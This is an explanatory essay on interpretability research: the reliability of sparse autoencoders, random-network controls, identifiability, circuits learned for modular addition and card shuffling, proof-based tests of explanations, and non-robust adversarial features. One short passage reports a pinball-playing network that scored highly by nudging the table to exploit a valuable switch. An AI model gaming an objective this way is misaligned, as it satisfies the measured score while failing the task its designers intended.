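Larger dictionaries are more complete but less atomic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination and describe the blue square with a single entry, which training favours because it penalises active entries. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries.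 It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E.

The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they may not fully capture a feature for Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. A feature that nobody can interpret may be an odd combination of familiar parts, so researchers could try this decomposition before calling it alien.

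### Searching where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A common type of analysis found apparent brain activity, because some of the thousands of measurements will pass a statistical test by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. Correcting for the number of comparisons made the salmon's apparent activity disappear, but a record of a network's computation may fit several explanations even after careful statistics. The paper therefore proposes that researchers treat each explanation as a statistical and causal hypothesis and test it against alternatives.

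A network with random weights is the obvious control, because it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers of similar size. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and had a language model describe the features. In many cases, especially in the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained network.

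The features probably came from the text, because even a random network gives each word a consistent pattern of activation, which a sparse autoencoder can pick out. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained network fresh noise in place of each word, the scores fell to near chance. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from the trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. The usual score doesn't reflect this difference. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and of chess networks had found clearer differences between trained and random versions.

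Repeating the search distinguishes a trained model from a random one much better than scoring descriptions of their features does. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared across seeds, while a large share did for the trained model. Descriptions of the random model's features could still score highly. Researchers can also measure reproducibility for features that nobody can interpret.

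Another check is to randomise the dictionary and keep the trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the encoder's or the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, decoder directions could move as long as their cosine similarity with their starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. This version nearly matched ordinary sparse autoencoders, with description scores of about 0.87 against 0.90. It did equally well on a test of whether one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, can be changed without changing others.

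The mild version is only partly random, because the dictionary can still learn a good deal. Suppose r is a direction's random starting value and u is any useful direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction 0.8r + 0.6u satisfies the rule and has a cosine of 0.6 with u. Fully fixed directions gave clearly worse results. Dictionaries of one type explained 58% to 60% of the variance in activations, compared with 85% normally, and scores on the fact-changing test fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6.

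One sparse autoencoder with a fully random decoder matched the ordinary version on a test that looks for a single feature tracking a given concept. Both scored 0.70. Among more than 70,000 features, one may well track the concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. If a structure does much better than these random versions, there is a stronger case that it reflects something in the network.

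### What theory guarantees

Two runs may disagree because training went badly, which better training could fix. They may also disagree because several descriptions fit the activations equally well, in which case more data of the same kind would not help. Identifiability is the question of whether only one description fits the evidence, ignoring trivial differences such as the order of the entries.

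Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, describe a theorem about networks that classify objects. It assumes that a list of hidden factors z, such as an object's size and brightness, produced each image. Under certain conditions, the network's representation y is then a linear function of those factors:

y = Az

A is a fixed table of numbers. For example, if size is s and brightness is b, one neuron might hold s + b and another s − b. Adding the two and halving the result recovers s, but other weighted sums of the neurons give 2s + b or s − 3b just as easily. The theorem guarantees that the factors can be recovered, but it doesn't identify their directions or give a reason to prefer s.

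The conditions are demanding. The data must form clusters of a particular kind, training must reach the lowest possible loss, and the representation must have as many dimensions as there are factors. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition conflicts with superposition, where features outnumber dimensions.

Sparsity can narrow down the directions. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about dictionaries with d entries that reconstruct a set of activations exactly, using at most k entries each time. Provided that different combinations of up to k entries never produce the same activation, and that the examples are varied enough, any two such dictionaries are the same apart from the order and scale of their entries. The theorem provides a suitable set of examples of size

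n = k × C(d, k)²

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from d. For 16,384 entries with only two active at a time, n is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples may be enough in practice. In an artificial test with 16 features and three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800, but TopK dictionaries came very close to the true features with 50,000. A more basic difficulty is that dictionaries for real language models do not reconstruct activations exactly.

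Korznikov and colleagues set a harder artificial test, with 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. The features were identifiable in that case, so the other three failed because training did not find them. The true features in real activations are unknown, so a researcher would see only the respectable reconstruction score and could not tell whether the autoencoder had recovered them.

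Explanations of whole computations have a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues (2025) enumerated candidate explanations for networks tiny enough to check exhaustively, and found that different ones fitted the same network. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is an extreme case, since it shows that sufficiently flexible maps can match any algorithm to a network. Song and colleagues acknowledge such findings, but answer that a decomposition is much more useful to science if it is stable, even if it is not the only possible one. That is reasonable, but stability alone does not show that the network computes in those units, because two runs with the same bias towards short descriptions could produce the same wrong decomposition.

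### Agreement between separately trained networks

Retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same network tests the method, but researchers have to compare different networks to find out whether a structure is peculiar to one of them. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text.

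Neurons in separately trained networks do not correspond to one another, so researchers often compare how each network arranges the same inputs. Two networks match locally if inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both, and globally if the whole pattern of distances between inputs is similar. They would match locally but not globally if, for example, both placed wolves near huskies and vans near lorries, but one placed the animals farther from the vehicles.

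Such comparisons need a chance control too. Some look for a linear map that turns one network's activations into the other's. If the first network has more neurons than there are test images, a perfect map usually exists even when the second set of activations is random. Pierucci and colleagues report that when Gröger, Wen and Brbić adjusted the similarity measures for model size, the evidence for global agreement became much weaker, but local agreement remained. Gröger, Wen and Brbić call this more modest view the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

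If they are right, a good way to compare an unnamed structure across networks is to look at which inputs it groups together. Suppose the 20 chest scans that score highest on direction 417 in one network are also close neighbours in a network trained at other hospitals. Scans of the same disease might be close together anyway, so researchers would compare the 20 with other sets of scans matched for diagnosis. If the 20 were still unusually close, the grouping would be unlikely to be an accident of one network's training, even if nobody knew what the scans had in common.

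They might have nothing medically important in common. Both groups of hospitals may use portable scanners for their sickest patients, and both networks may have learned to recognise the images those scanners produce. Networks trained on similar data can share a misleading shortcut as easily as a fact about lungs. The agreement is evidence that the structure is real, in the sense that it does not depend on one training run, but not that it tracks disease.

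Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could arrive at the same distinction without people being able to describe it adequately. They also mention a proposal that features shared between networks are especially likely to match responses in human brains. If so, a search that keeps only shared features would tend to discard the ones furthest from human thought. A more capable network may also have learned a distinction that the others have not. Failing to find a structure in other networks therefore does not show that it is absent from the first, where researchers can still test its role by intervening on it.

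## Unfamiliar representations that have been worked out mathematically

Two training runs can produce the same structure without anyone knowing what the network does with it. For a few small networks, however, researchers have worked out most of the computation. They chose tasks for which they could list every input and its correct answer, and found that the networks had learned methods few people would have thought of.

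### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps round like a clock, so that four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The sum a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary token, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

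The trained network turns each number into an angle. For a given frequency k, the number a gets the angle 2πka/p, and the network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. To add two numbers, it adds their angles. With w = 2πk/p, the cosine of the total is

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and lower otherwise. It does this for several frequencies and adds the results, with some weight on each. With equal weights, the score is

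score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. With k = 1, the angle for 3 is about 154° and the angle for 6 is about 309°. They add up to 463°, which is equivalent to 103°, the angle for 2. So c = 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.62. With k = 1, 2 and 3 together, c = 2 scores 3, because a + b − c is 7 and all three cosines are 1. For c = 3, the cosines are 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90, which add up to −0.5. The other wrong answers give the same three cosines in a different order, so they also score −0.5. The extra frequencies increase the right answer's lead over the closest wrong answers from 0.38 to 3.5.

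This matters more when p is larger. When p is 113, the closest wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

These frequencies order the numbers in an unusual way. At k = 52, the nearest neighbours of 0 on the circle are 50 and 63, followed by 13 and 100. A direction that represents the cosine at this frequency therefore scores highest for 0, 50, 63, 13 and 100. Someone who saw only that list would struggle to say what the numbers had in common and might well call the direction alien, even though cos(2π × 52a/113) describes it completely.

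Ablation strongly supports this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. The final weights compute the scores from ten directions in the neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these directions, the loss halved, and when they removed them, the network did worse than uniform guessing. The formula, with a fitted weight for each frequency, also explained 95% of the variance in the scores across all pairs and answers.

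The account also helps explain grokking. When Nanda and colleagues restricted partly trained versions of the network to the five frequencies, performance started to improve well before the unrestricted network did any better on new pairs. The circular scheme had been forming gradually while the network still relied on what it had memorised.

### The clock and the pizza

These ablations show which ingredients the network needs, but they reveal less about how it combines them. Adding angles requires multiplication, and an ordinary neuron only adds weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the original analysis did not explain how the neurons produce the required terms.

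Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a scheme that does not need multiplication. They trained networks to add modulo 59. In some of them they fixed the attention, the part of a transformer that could most easily multiply two inputs. These networks still placed the numbers on circles, but they seemed to average the two points instead of adding the angles. The average falls inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line the average is near, as if it were choosing a slice of pizza. The resulting score at each frequency is

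|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle, because points on nearly opposite sides average to a point near the centre, where all the slices meet. In the earlier example of 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer now scores 1.75 in total and the best wrong answer 0.22. For 3 + 3, the first factor is always 1, so the scores are 3 and −0.5, as before. Several circles help because a pair that is nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. One network was right 32.8% of the time when restricted to a single circle and 91.4% with three.

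For each of three circles in that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs and the clock formula about 75%. Ablating frequencies could not have distinguished the two schemes, because both use the same circles.

More recent work disputes whether there are two algorithms at all. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined all the neurons that share a frequency as one group, including those in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a clock and a pizza. They model the total that a first-layer neuron receives as

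cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)

where φ is a shift that differs between neurons. If the shift is the same for both numbers, two quantities determine the whole group: cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the pizza's average, multiplied by two. In both published networks, two dimensions did explain more than 99% of the variance in the group they examined. After training hundreds more networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

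*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a single algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. But Zhong and colleagues found that the score for the right answer depended strongly on a − b in their pizza network and only weakly in their clock network. The two networks may therefore process the same first-layer pattern differently after the first layer.

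Researchers agree that the circles exist. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes them as a pattern that appears reliably across studies of modular addition, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of why training produces them. After more than three years of work on a one-layer network, researchers are much more certain about what it represents than about the steps it follows.

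### Three accounts of shuffling cards

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine rearrangements. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two of these in a row has the same effect as doing a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call a collection that combines in this way a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with a single hidden layer to predict the result of combining two rearrangements.

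Their explanation comes from representation theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns each member of a group a matrix, or square table of numbers. (Mathematicians call the assignment a representation, in a sense unrelated to neural networks.) Multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. If ρ(a) is the matrix for shuffle a, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

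1. Convert the inputs a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply these to get ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined shuffle.
3. Score each answer c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the matrix for the shuffle that undoes c, then adding up the numbers on the diagonal.

If c is the correct answer, the last multiplication gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. The circular scheme for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the diagonal sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

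In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, two sets of matrices explained nearly all the variance in its encoding of the inputs and about 85% of the variance in its scores. When the researchers removed the product of the larger matrices from the neurons, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, much worse than uniform guessing. Networks trained from different random starts often used different sets of matrices.

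Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and architecture and came to a different conclusion. In their account, a typical neuron checks a fact about one card. Suppose it tests whether the combined shuffle takes the card in position 1 to position 5. This happens only if the first shuffle takes that card to the position from which the second shuffle takes a card to position 5. The neuron gives the five possible middle positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first shuffle, and the same values with opposite signs for the second. The two values add up to zero exactly when the positions match. A positive total activates the neuron, which counts against every answer that takes the card in position 1 to position 5. Another neuron with the signs reversed responds to negative totals. With 25 facts of this kind, one for each pair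 of starting and final positions, the network can identify any shuffle.

The set of all shuffles that take card 1 to position 5 is an example of a coset. Stander and colleagues found that most neurons gave nearly the same value to every shuffle in a coset. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They also noted that a network using cosets would produce most of the same evidence cited for the matrix account, because functions that are constant on cosets correlate with the matrices. In their own account, all that matters is whether the total is zero, so letting neurons respond to negative totals as well as positive ones should do no harm. When they tested this change, it reduced the loss.

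*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both groups had identified a real property of individual neurons. The larger matrices are 4 × 4 and act on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, one for each card. The matrix for a shuffle rearranges the vectors just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. A neuron applies the input shuffle's matrix to one of these vectors and measures the result along a fixed direction. The value depends on the matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues said. It also depends only on where one card goes, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues said. Wu and colleagues proved that a function with both properties must have this form.

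Neither of the earlier accounts had explained how the neurons work together. In the new account, the network needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in a collection. This explains why networks learn one of two sets of matrices much more often than the other, even though the two have the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. The smallest suitable collection has five vectors for the common set and ten for the rare one, so the network needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

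Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction as before. An explanation can therefore pass a reasonable series of interventions and still be wrong, even for a network with one hidden layer.

### Proof as a test of an explanation

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, introduced by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running such a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves how accurate it is and requires no understanding of how it works, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Someone who does understand the network should be able to skip most of the inputs and still guarantee a high accuracy.

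These networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy the number they attend to. One can turn this explanation into a proof of a minimum accuracy by assuming the worst about everything it leaves out. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though a bad explanation gives a useless guarantee, such as at least 0%. One can judge an explanation by how close its guarantee comes to the true accuracy and how much computation the proof takes.

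The networks' true accuracy averaged 99.92%. A proof that used part of the explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3% and took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking everything. Another proof used more of the explanation and took 2²¹ operations, but it guaranteed only 70.2%. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding. The guarantees weakened because the explanation did not match the networks exactly.

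Wu and colleagues' proofs compare the real network with an idealised one that follows the explanation perfectly. The modular addition formula illustrates this. With p = 7 and three frequencies, the right answer scores 3.5 higher than any other answer for all 49 pairs, and checking one pair is enough because the score depends only on a + b − c. If one can also prove that the real network's lead is never more than 3 below the formula's, the real network must be right for every pair. The hard part is proving this limit with less computation than running the network on all 49 pairs.

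For the shuffling task, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Proofs based on the five-vector account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. For about half of the networks, the proofs guaranteed nothing. The researchers examined these failures and found that many of the networks departed from the explanation in ways nobody had noticed, for example by having no neuron for some pairs of vectors.

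Proofs based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, even though the coset account is partly right. So while a strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, a useless one is only weak evidence against it, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The explanation may be correct but incomplete, or the researchers may have translated it badly into a proof.

This test suits unfamiliar structures because a computer can check the guarantee even if nobody has a name for what the explanation refers to. It should also give some protection against maps flexible enough to match any algorithm to any network, because a map that performs the network's computation would have to be included in the proof, making it longer. But the test requires an exact measure of performance, and a proof of high accuracy does not show that people could understand the explanation.

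### A fractal predicted in advance

In all the cases above, researchers trained a network and then looked for an explanation. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) instead started from a theory of what a network should represent and then checked whether it did.

Suppose a machine is always in one of three hidden states, A, B or C, and prints one letter at each step. It prints the letter of its current state with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Someone who sees only the letters cannot be sure of the state but can calculate how likely each one is. The probabilities start at one third each. After the letter A they become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and after allowing for a possible move they are 0.73, 0.135 and 0.135. These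 three numbers are a belief state, and they contain everything in the past letters that helps to predict future ones.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new letter moves the point, so there are three possible points after one letter, up to nine after two, and up to 59,049 after ten. For some machines, including the one in the study, the points form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers could calculate this fractal before looking inside the network.

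Researchers trained a transformer to predict the next letter and then looked for a linear projection from its activations to the belief states. The projected activations closely resembled the predicted fractal, even though the network had never received the hidden states or their probabilities.

The researchers needed the correct belief states to find the projection, so it is a kind of probe. But a linear projection can only rotate, stretch and flatten a cloud of points, so it could not produce such intricate detail from unrelated activations unless they had about as many dimensions as there are points. The match is therefore strong evidence that the network tracks the belief states, although only an intervention could show that its later computation depends on them.

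A probe can find only what somebody has thought to label. The study suggests a way round this problem, because the researchers calculated the labels from the theory and nobody had to recognise the fractal or have a word for it. However, they could do this only because they knew exactly how the machine worked, and nobody has a comparable description of the process that produces English text.

### Whether a mathematical description makes a representation human

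These representations probably all fall within H, the set that people can relate to their own concepts. Sines, cosines and the mathematics of groups are much older than computers. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of their algorithm, but it combines familiar parts. The best candidate for a distinction that people lacked is the collection of vectors that the matrices swap. Wu and colleagues had to coin a term for it, "ρ-set", but defining it takes only a few lines of textbook language. These are therefore at most learnable representations, which people have now learned.

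One might object that a formula is not a concept. A person can calculate cos(2π × 52a/113) without any sense of what 0, 50 and 63 have in common. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who consider compression closely connected with understanding, make the related point that a zip file is shorter than the original but does not generally help anyone understand it.

However, the formula for modular addition does much more than compress data. People can use it to explain why the network needs several frequencies and to predict what will happen when one of them is removed, and it applies just as well to other values of p. They could not reason this way from a bare list of coordinates. Whether a mathematical description makes a representation part of H should depend on what people can do with the description.

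These successes are weak evidence about networks in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by any network that generalises, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Modular addition and shuffling fit the conjecture, but researchers chose these tasks partly because the mathematics was already available. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis would be harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because some have no known analytical algorithm. Even though the mathematics of shuffling was known, Wu and colleagues claimed to understand only about half of their networks.

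### Attempts at larger models

The analysis of modular addition took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues thought larger models would require automated methods. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate compact proofs, so that researchers would not have to write a new one for each model. The method uses a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but rebuilds the activations at many layers from one set of features. It can turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model that crosscoder was trained on.

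These proofs do not yet guarantee anything about a whole language model. In the main test, which used a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the guarantees were informative within a single layer of neurons but vacuous across the whole model. One reason is that a proof has to assume the worst about how errors build up. If a crosscoder introduces an error of at most 0.01 at each of ten layers, and each layer can at most double the errors that reach it, the guaranteed limit on the final error is 10.23, even if the actual errors mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues had already identified the same difficulty in their much smaller networks.

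Interactions between features are another source of error. The proof treats each neuron's response to a given input as if a single feature determined it, but in ordinary crosscoders the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. A penalty during training raised this share to 80% but made the reconstruction about 20% worse. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without a penalty.

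*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses existing software for verifying neural networks to find circuits with provable guarantees. Circuits are the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. The method does not yet work on state-of-the-art models because the software cannot handle them.

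## Checking a representation against the world

A computer-checked guarantee about a network is a claim about the model, not the world. The difference hardly matters for modular addition, because researchers already know every correct answer. But in a network that reads chest scans, direction 417 could appear in every training run, change the predictions when researchers ablate it, and follow an exact formula, yet still track the make of the scanner. To find out whether it tracks something in patients' lungs, researchers need evidence from outside the network.

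### Features that predict well but mean nothing to people

Adversarial examples, such as the panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after someone adds faint noise, seem to show that networks rely on nonsense. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the noise often alters something that really does help to identify the animal. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful when, for some ρ above zero,

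average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to every image. That is, for some γ above zero,

average of [lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Suppose a feature averages 0.3 on cats (y = +1) and −0.3 on dogs (y = −1), so the average of y · f(x) is 0.3. If faint noise can move the feature by 0.5 in either direction, the worst case is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the feature points to the wrong animal. This feature is useful but not robust. A feature that averages 0.8 on cats and −0.8 on dogs, and that noise can move by only 0.1, is both useful and robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

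Ilyas and colleagues tested whether ordinary photographs contain useful features that are not robust by building a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They took a picture of a dog, for example, picked another class, such as cat, and added faint noise until a standard classifier labelled the picture a cat. They then labelled the altered picture "cat", although anyone would still see a dog. They did this to every picture, trained a new classifier on the results, and tested it on ordinary pictures with the right labels.

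In one version, the new class was random. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original pictures and 10% for guessing. In the other version, each class always became the same other class, so that every dog became a cat, for example. Accuracy fell to 43.7%, but this is the stronger result. When the new class is random, the noise may add faint traces of that class's visible features, and a later analysis found that such traces could produce a small amount of accuracy. When every dog becomes a cat, a classifier that learned from the visible features would call real dogs cats, so those features could only lower its accuracy. The new classifier must have learned from something in the noise that real photographs of cats also contain.

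Eric Wallace replied that information had leaked from the first classifier to the second, because the first had learned from correct labels and determined what noise was added. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but answer that only the non-robust features could have carried the information. That seems right, and whatever its source, the information helps classify pictures that neither classifier had trained on. But the features could still be patterns left by the way people gathered or shrank the pictures, rather than facts about cats. The test and training pictures come from the same collection, so such patterns would help classify both.

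Not all adversarial noise exploits features of the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) successfully repeated the relabelling experiment, but they also describe "adversarial bugs", which exploit a weakness specific to one trained network. To distinguish the two kinds of noise, they trained four more copies of the classifier from different random starts. If noise changes the copies' outputs about as much as a real change of class would, it has probably altered a feature of the data. If it fools only the original network, it is probably exploiting a bug.

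Slight changes to a picture also easily disrupt bugs. Crawford and colleagues made noise designed not to fool the copies, then slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures. About 86% of the pictures went back to their correct labels, while 95% of those with ordinary adversarial noise kept their wrong ones. Neither test requires knowing what the noise means. But a feature that all five networks share could still depend on how such networks process images.

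### Artefacts that carry information

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests that non-robust features might be artefacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. He thinks this debate overlooked that possibility, since critics treated the features as noise and Ilyas and colleagues treated them as genuine patterns in the data.

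An artefact can mislead people and still carry information. As a train passes, its horn seems to drop in pitch, and a naive listener may conclude that the horn itself has changed. Someone who understands the Doppler effect can use the drop to estimate the train's speed.

Another of Buckner's examples is closer to what networks do. Adding up smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps between two levels, but the total always overshoots beside the jump, by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot is useful for locating the jump but misleading about the signal's level there. In a heartbeat recording, it could help a doctor time the beats, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake. Buckner accepts that whether a pattern counts as an artefact may therefore depend on what people want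 to use it for.

Artefacts are much safer once researchers know their source. Early image generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in their pictures. Researchers traced it to the step size of one operation in the network and reduced it by replacing that operation. If direction 417 came from the way a certain brand of scanner sharpens images, it might predict disease at every hospital that uses the brand and then stop working after a software update. A researcher who knew its origin could anticipate the failure.

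Some fragile features may be what Gabriel Goh calls "containments", which mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Buckner suggests treating these as unwanted artefacts, because the useful part alone would work at least as well. But Ilyas and colleagues argue that containments can't explain their experiment, because noise that changed only the useless part would have taught the second classifier nothing about real pictures.

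Buckner does not dismiss all such features as artefacts either. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, where most people have three, and can see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that people cannot. To tell such cases from artefacts, Buckner proposes triangulation, a method from sociology. Sociologists often have no fully trustworthy method, so they ask the same question in several ways and give more weight to answers that agree. Similarly, a feature that appears under very different training methods is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

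### Features that depend on the training method

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They followed the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to build one training set meant to contain only robust features and another meant to contain only non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set in four ways. One method used class labels, and the other three trained networks without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in missing patches or remove noise. They used linear probes to measure how well each network's activations identified a picture's class.

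Each score is a method's accuracy with the robust or non-robust features divided by its accuracy after training on ordinary pictures, so a score of 1 means that nothing useful is missing. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.79 for the robust features and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. The non-robust features worked well only when training used labels. Similarly, adversarial pictures usually fooled networks of other designs that had also learned from labels, but they rarely fooled a network that had learned in another way, even if its design was the same.

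Li and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method and not real features. They count a feature as truly useful only if it helps under every training method, but a network can learn to fill in missing patches of an image without preserving a faint pattern that distinguishes cats from dogs. That pattern could still be a reliable sign of a cat, just as some colours in plumage are real even though most people can't see them.

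Their results do weaken one argument for such features. Agreement among many classifiers is weaker evidence for a feature if all of them learned from labels, because they all tend to use whatever predicts those labels. If direction 417 also appeared in a network trained only to fill in missing parts of scans, it would be harder to dismiss as a by-product of predicting diagnoses.

### The Actually Smart Hans problem

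Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, but an investigation found that it was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Researchers use its name for networks that succeed by relying on features that work only in the training and test data. One network achieved superhuman scores on a video game of pinball, but a map of what affected its decisions showed that the flippers hardly mattered. The network nudged the virtual table to keep the ball rolling over a valuable switch. On a real machine, this nudging would soon have ended the game.

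In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) describes the opposite case. A network may succeed by using features that hold across large, complicated data sets and are very useful for prediction, but for which researchers have no concept. Researchers would then be unable to explain the network's success or build theories on what it had found. Boge thinks current networks make this worse because they lack the related concepts they would need to explain themselves.

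Protein folding is perhaps the nearest real example. In a 2020 competition, DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 predicted about two thirds of the test structures to within the accuracy of laboratory measurements. This is strong evidence that something inside the program tracks how proteins fold, though the competition tested only the program's outputs and not any particular internal structure. Better predictions also need not bring understanding. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, a protein-folding game, who said in January 2020, before AlphaFold2 appeared, that the earlier AlphaFold had not directly increased anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

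Boge also describes a particle physics experiment that suggests how to look for features that nobody has a concept for. Physicists trained a network to pick out simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical particle. They usually do this by calculating quantities such as the particle's mass from the energies and momenta of the particles it decays into. The network received only those energies and momenta. To test whether it still relied on mass, the physicists reweighted the collisions so that every mass was equally common and mass no longer helped to pick out the right ones. In one simulation, the network then did no better than chance. To get the same result in another, they also had to remove information about the different angles at which electrons and positrons fly off.

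In both simulations, familiar physics accounted for everything the network had learned to use. If the network had still beaten chance after the physicists removed every quantity they could think of, they would have had evidence that it was using something absent from their list, even without knowing what that was. However, it might have been an artefact of the simulation, and Boge notes that simulated collisions contain many of these.

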